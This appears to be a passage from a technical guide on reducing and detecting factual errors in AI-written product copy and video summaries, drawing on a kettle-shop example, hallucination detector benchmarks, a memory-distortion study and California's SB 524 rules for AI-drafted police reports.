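Restricting the model's word choice can come too late to prevent an error. Suppose the record has no boiling time, but the draft has reached "boils in under", and the model's probabilities for the next word are 70% for "three", 25% for "two", 0.02% for "1.7" and 0.01% for "2,200". If the program allows only numbers from the record, rescaling raises the probability of "1.7" to 67%, and the advertisement will probably give a boiling time of under 1.7 minutes. Because the mistake was starting the phrase, the program should go back to the last point where the sentence could end and forbid "boils in" unless the record has a boiling time.

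Forbidding phrases is less reliable than forcing values because a ban, like the phrase filter for Bing advertisements, covers only the phrases on its list. The model could still make an unwanted claim in unlisted words, such as "pop it in the dishwasher". Giving the model a plan before it writes limits its topics better.

### Leaving a detail out

Tian and colleagues let their model output a blank, instead of requiring a word at every step, whenever a word's confidence fell below a threshold. The blank stayed in place while the model generated the rest of the text, and the program deleted it at the end.

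| Version | Faithful | Table coverage | Fully fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.6% | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Blanks below 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% |
| Blanks below 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% |

Both thresholds improved faithfulness without reducing coverage, but the stricter one produced more awkward sentences. Deleting "three" from "boils in under three minutes" would break the phrase, so the shop should drop the whole clause.

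Low probability is a poor reason to drop a detail, because a model may split probability between "holds 1.7 litres" and "has a 1.7-litre capacity" when both are correct, yet give an invented boiling time a probability close to 1. It is safer for the program to include "boils a litre in…" only when the record's boiling-time field has a value, and otherwise end the sentence.

### Where the contrast breaks down

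Contrastive decoding measures whether a word depends on the video, not whether it is true, so it can preserve a false claim shown on screen, such as the slogan "Boils in 60 seconds!" If the slogan stays legible in the damaged video, "60" might score 4.0 with the real video and 3.9 with the damaged one, while the vaguer "a few" scores 3.0 and 2.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the new scores are 4.1 and 3.1, so the false claim keeps its full 1.0 lead. Making the slogan illegible in the damaged video is worse. If the damaged score for "60" drops to 1.0, its new score is 7.0, because the contrast treats the slogan as strong visual evidence. The shop has to mask the slogan in the real video as well.

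A true word can end up scoring lower than a false one because it is easy to guess. Even with a badly damaged clip, a model will predict that a kettle fills a mug. Suppose "mug" scores 4.0 with the intact clip and 3.9 with the damaged one, while the false word "bowl" scores 3.5 and 2.6. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives 4.1 for "mug" and 4.4 for "bowl". The plausibility filter doesn't remove "bowl", since it started with about 60% of the probability of "mug". Product copy is full of predictable true words, so this could happen often.

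These methods also need access that many commercial services don't provide. Contrastive decoding requires scores for the candidate words at every step and control over which one comes next, but a service may return only finished text or the probabilities of a few top words. SEASON also uses the model's attention, and MACD uses the model's gradients, which show how a change in the video would affect its predictions. In practice, a shop needs a model it can run itself.

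A customer of a closed service may still be able to lower the temperature, which moves sampling towards greedy decoding. Placeholders such as "[capacity]" also work with a closed service, because the customer's own program fills them in afterwards.

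## Checking drafts before publication

Better inputs, training and word choice reduce false claims but don't eliminate them, so the shop still has to check each draft before customers read it. The check has four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in the record and the clip.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. Correct the claim, delete it or pass it to a person.

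A program can correct a claim if the source contains the right value. If a draft says the steel-coloured kettle holds two litres, the program can replace that with the 1.7 litres given in the record. A claim like "dishwasher safe" can be deleted, because neither source mentions it and the advertisement doesn't need it. An editor's time is best spent on claims that may be true and would help to sell the kettle, such as "stainless steel".

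Deleting a claim often damages the text around it. In the shop's first draft, the boiling time shares a sentence with other claims, and cutting it leaves the fragment "You fill it, press the switch and pour, and with 2,200 watts". A language model that repairs the sentence may add a new claim, so the repaired version needs checking too.

Checking the statements in a draft won't reveal what it leaves out, so someone also has to go through the shop's list of required facts, such as the capacity, and check that each one appears in the text.

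### Replacing wrong values

*Automatic Controllable Product Copywriting for E-Commerce* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that writes product recommendations for JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. A language model receives the product information and an aspect to emphasise, such as a computer's screen or cooling. Because such models are likely to misstate facts about a product, a module then uses product knowledge to correct or filter every text.

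A correction step like this can use regular expressions, which are patterns that a program searches for in a text. A simple pattern for the kettle's capacity is `[0-9.]+ ?(litres|L)`, which matches a number followed by "litres" or "L". The program compares this number with the capacity field and replaces it if the two differ. For example, it can change "holds 2 litres" to "holds 1.7 litres" without another call to a language model.

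Applied to the shop's first draft, patterns for capacity, power and time would give these results:

| Phrase | Result |
|---|---|
| "1.7 litres" | Matches the record and stays |
| "2,200 watts" | Matches the record and stays |
| "under three minutes" | The program can flag it if the pattern covers numbers written as words, but has no value to replace it with |
| "stainless steel" | Missed |
| "dishwasher safe" | Missed |
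| "loved by families" | Missed |

The program would miss three of the draft's four errors and could only flag the other. It would have been more useful for the old basketball reports, where 44% of the errors were wrong numbers. A list of risky phrases could include "dishwasher safe", but it would have the same gaps as the filter for Bing advertisements.

Automatic replacement can also create errors. Suppose a draft about a kettle says "for a single mug, 0.3 litres is enough". A program that replaces every number of litres with the kettle's recorded capacity would change this to 1.7 litres, and customers would read that they need to boil that much for one mug. The program should replace a number only if the nearby words identify the field, as "holds" does for capacity, and send other mismatches to the editor. It should also log its replacements. If it keeps changing the same value for one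 product, somebody should check whether the record is wrong.

### Judging claims against the video

A claim about the clip can't be checked against a data field, so the shop needs a detector, which is a program or model that judges whether the video supports the claim. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues tested 15 systems as detectors using VidHalLoc, the benchmark whose eight error types appeared in an earlier section.

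Each item pairs a true statement with a version in which one detail is false. For the kettle clip, the pair could be "the camera zooms out as she pours" and "the camera zooms in as she pours". As in ELV-Halluc, a detector gets an item right only if it accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. A coin toss for each statement would score 25% on average.

The test used 800 items, 100 for each error type. The best of the four dedicated detectors, FIFA, succeeded in 34.63% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, succeeded in 83.63%.

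| System | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| Owl-Con | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| PAC-S | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |

FIFA splits a text into facts and checks each one with other models. It rejected most of the false statements, but also more than half of the true ones. PAC-S and EMScore, which measure how similar a text is to the video frames, did much worse than random guessing. The two statements in a pair share nearly all their words, so they probably get nearly the same score and pass or fail together.

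A general video-language model is therefore a better choice for the shop than any of these dedicated detectors. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model the shop could run itself, did almost as well as Gemini 3 Flash.

Even the best systems had trouble with movement. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in only 56% of cases involving actions in captions and 59% of cases involving questions about the camera. For camera movements in captions, GPT-5 succeeded in 36% of cases and Qwen3.6-27B in 60%. These weaknesses matter more for match commentary, which mostly describes actions, than for copy about a kettle's colour.

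Each false statement in the benchmark contains one deliberate error, but a real draft may contain several that affect one another. The benchmark's videos average about 50 seconds, so the results don't show how well a detector would check a recap of a whole season.

### Errors by stronger writing models

Saito and colleagues tested 21 detectors on captions for still images, and their results show that a detector's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. They scored each detector by how often it rated a correct sentence above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50 and a perfect detector would score 100.

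GPT-5 scored 85 at detecting errors in captions by ShareGPT, an older model, but only 60 on those by Gemini 3 Pro. No detector scored above 62 on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Stronger models make fewer errors, but their errors tend to be subtle. If a team switches to a better writing model, its detector may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors.

Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average, scoring 80, but it scored only 54 on its own captions. Detectors generally favoured text written by the same model, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with its own video captions.

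Detectors were also biased toward accepting sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not they were correct. Because the detectors processed each sentence separately, the cause is probably how opening sentences are written. An editor who can check only some of the unflagged sentences should include the openings, which in an advertisement are also the sentences customers are most likely to read.

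### Marking the faulty words

When a detector rejects a whole sentence, the editor still has to find the error in it. The HLVC dataset, from *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, tests whether models can mark the exact words that are wrong.

Two older models wrote one-sentence captions for 2,000 clips. Annotators decided whether each caption contained a hallucination. If it did, they tagged the faulty words, then corrected them with as few changes as possible. The dataset contains 1,167 video-caption pairs, each with at least one marked error.

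One example caption describes a man playing the drums in the school, but the video shows a woman and doesn't reveal the place. Annotators mark "man" and "in the school", but not the drums. An editor has to replace "man", because the sentence needs a person, but can cut "in the school".

The model being tested labels each word (strictly, each token) as hallucinated (1) or not (0). A match is exact if the model marked the same run of words as the annotators, and partial if the two runs overlap by at least one word.

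The researchers tested five small models on 500 of the pairs, before and after training them on captions with artificial errors. VideoLLaMA3 gave the best results after training:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Words labelled correctly | 78.5% | 82.9% |
| Marked words that were really wrong | 31.0% | 68.6% |
| Wrong words that the model marked | 1.6% | 34.3% |
| Exact matches | 1.3% | 30.1% |
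| Partial matches | 2.1% | 45.6% |

The first row shows fairly good results even before training, but only because most words in a caption are correct. A model that marks almost no words as errors is right about those words but misses nearly every error.

After training, the model still missed about two thirds of the wrong words. An editor can use its marks as a starting point, but unmarked words may still be wrong. Every test caption contained an error, so the results don't show how often the model would mark words in a correct caption. Larger, newer models may do better, but the study didn't test any.

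The training experiment is useful for a team that wants to train its own detector. With 500 examples marked by people, VideoLLaMA3 reached 55.6% on a score that combines the second and third rows of the table and gives more weight to the second. With 500 artificial examples it reached 42.5%, and it needed about 5,000 to match the first score. A team could start with a few hundred marked drafts of its own and add artificial examples of the error types that rarely occur in them.

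### How much work a detector saves

Suppose the shop's drafts contain 1,000 sentences, 50 of them wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong sentences and also flags 10% of the correct ones. The number of flags is

$$0.80 \times 50 + 0.10 \times 950 = 40 + 95 = 135.$$

Only 40 of the 135 flagged sentences, or 30%, are actually wrong, and 10 errors get through unflagged.

If an editor reads the flagged sentences and corrects all 40 errors in them, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. A program that deletes every flagged sentence leaves 10 errors in the remaining 865 sentences, which is almost the same rate, but it also deletes 95 correct sentences.

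The saving in time is smaller than it looks. If each draft has ten sentences and the flags fall independently, the share of drafts with at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.865^{10} \approx 77\%.$$

The editor reads far fewer sentences but still has to open about three-quarters of the drafts and watch the clip for many of them.

The share of flags that are real errors also depends on how good the writing model is. With $e$ as the share of sentences that are wrong, $r$ as the share of errors the detector catches and $f$ as the share of correct sentences it flags, that share is

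$$\frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,f}.$$

| Wrong sentences in 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct sentences flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

As the writing model improves, more of the editor's work goes into rejecting false alarms. An editor who finds that 13 of 14 flags are wrong may stop taking the flags seriously.

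For an accurate writing model, the number of false alarms therefore matters as much as the number of errors caught. If the VidHalLoc rates applied to the shop's 1,000 sentences, Gemini 3 Flash would catch 42 of the 50 errors and flag 17 correct sentences. GPT-5 would catch 46 but flag 156 correct sentences, and FIFA would catch 44 and flag 530. The shop's own rates will differ, because its errors aren't evenly split among the eight types.

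A second detector can catch more errors or reduce false alarms, depending on how the two detectors' results are combined. Suppose both have the rates in the first example and make their mistakes independently. Flagging every sentence that either detector marks as wrong would catch 48 errors, but also flag about 180 correct sentences. Flagging only the sentences that both mark as wrong would catch 32 errors and flag about 10 correct sentences. Real detectors tend to have trouble with the same things, such as actions and camera movements, so a second one will usually help less than this.

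These calculations also assume that the editor recognises every error the detector flags. If the editor misses a tenth of them, 14 errors remain instead of 10, so human review needs testing as much as the software does.

### How a wrong summary affects memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno examined how accurately AI models summarise a simple video and how a misleading summary affects people who have seen the video. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the study in detail.

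The researchers used two animated clips of a car accident, each about 25 seconds long. A red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips are nearly identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other has a yield sign.

ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised every clip five times, giving 20 summaries in total. The prompt required a factual, neutral text of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts.

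Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. Nineteen didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The average summary left out 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of the summaries added things that weren't in the video, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

Sampling too few frames could explain why a model missed the moment of impact, but it is a less convincing explanation for missing the whole accident, since the pedestrian's fall and recovery would take longer. The required length may have encouraged the additions, because 300 words is a lot for a short clip in which little happens apart from the collision.

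Twenty summaries of two similar clips, all written from one prompt, are too few to estimate a general error rate, and both companies now offer stronger models. But the result shows why a check needs a list of required facts. A detector that checks each sentence separately could pass a careful description of the car, the road and the weather that omits the collision.

In the memory experiment, people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. The most important question was whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

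The researchers introduced the errors in the misleading summaries themselves. They edited AI-generated summaries, removing sentences about the details that differed between the clips and inserting AI-generated text about the other version, so someone who had seen a stop sign would read about a yield sign. The experiment tested the effect of one specific, believable error, and did not test whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it.

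The analysis included 328 people. Among those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. If the two groups were about the same size, the 44.8% figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is consistent with guessing. People remembered other details well, and 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place during the day or at night.

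The accurate summary may have caused some of the difference by reminding people of the right sign. Even so, the result agrees with many earlier studies of eyewitnesses. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed 1,242 people slides of an accident, then gave some of them false information about the road sign. The false information misled people more when they received it just before the memory test than soon after seeing the slides.

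According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), people were misled equally often whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI system or to a person. Neither their trust in AI nor their experience with it made a difference. *First Impressions* (2026) reports a similar gap between attitude and behaviour when AI summaries were shown with user reviews. Participants said they trusted the reviews more, but the AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they realised. A warning to be sceptical may therefore do little to help an editor who is already sceptical.

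The memory experiment shows that having seen a video at some point doesn't qualify a person to check a text about it. It doesn't show that human review is useless, because an editor can replay the clip, whereas the participants had to answer from memory.

### Police reports from body cameras

The risk is greatest when the reviewer is also a witness, as with police reports. *SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) describes tools that turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a first draft, which the officer must review and finalise. If a tool uses only the audio, it has no record of anything that happened silently, such as a person putting down a knife.

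An officer who reads such a draft a day after the incident is in much the same position as the people in the experiment, except that the officer took part in the event and may be able to replay the recording. Sim and colleagues didn't test a police product, so their finding that 19 of 20 summaries omitted the collision is not an error rate for police software.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and examined how an AI-generated police report affected their memory and their view of what had happened. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team reports that errors in the AI-generated report distorted both. Two safeguards, including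 active review, gave only partial protection.

California now has specific rules for these reports. According to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), the bill became law on 10 October 2025. It added section 13663 to the state's Penal Code, and Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* listed that section as current in August 2026. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires police agencies to have a policy for any official report that AI wrote fully or partly. The main requirements are:

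| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must name every AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it |
| Signature | The officer must confirm having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report |
| Audit trail | The agency must record who used the AI and which video and audio recordings, if any, went into the report |

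Under the same law, a draft, unlike the signed report, doesn't count as the officer's statement. Otherwise, a defence lawyer might treat a software error as something the officer had said.

The disclosure can appear on each page or in the body of the text. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tells staff to put the disclosure on every page and reminds them that they are responsible for the contents of their reports.

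Keeping the first draft is probably the most useful rule for finding errors later. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, argued that keeping the draft would let lawyers, judges and supervisors see which parts the software wrote and which the officer wrote. But comparing the draft with the final report shows only what the officer changed. An error the officer missed appears in both, and finding it requires the recording, which is why the audit trail is important.

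None of these rules requires the officer to watch the recording before signing, or before reading the draft. Signing makes the officer responsible for errors but doesn't make them easier to notice. Disclosure gives a court reason to be careful, but in the memory experiment, knowing that AI had written the summary did not protect readers.

### Footage before the draft

A safer procedure is for the reviewer to watch the footage first:

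1. Watch the video without the draft and note the main events, with their times.
2. Read the draft and find the moment in the video that supports each claim about it.
3. Compare the notes with the draft to see what it leaves out.

The notes give the reviewer a record that the draft can't influence. Looking up each claim also makes the reviewer find where the event happens, which a person can't do from a false memory, instead of judging whether the claim sounds right.

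Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first read the text only to judge whether it was clear on its own. An organization could ask one person to judge clarity and another to check the facts.

None of the experiments described here compared watching the video before reading the draft with watching it afterward, so the benefit of watching first is inferred from how misleading summaries affect memory. Checking the source first takes little time for the kettle, since the clip lasts 24 seconds and the record has three fields. For a police officer with an hour of recordings, it could use up much of the time the software is meant to save. The officer could at least replay the most important moments, such as the first blow, before opening the draft.

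Officers also have to report things that a camera doesn't record, such as a smell or something that happened behind them. They should write these details down before they read the draft, because they can't check them against the recording later.

A television season is too long to rewatch for every recap, but an editor who knows the series can check dates, deaths and endings against the relevant scenes. Checking the flashbacks this way would probably have caught the wrong decade in Amazon's *Fallout* recap.

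The shop can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its detectors. It changes one detail in each of 50 correct drafts, mixes them with ordinary ones and counts how many of the changes a reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The shop has to keep a list of the altered drafts so that none reaches a customer. Some alterations should remove an important fact instead of changing one, because a missing fact is harder to notice than a wrong one.
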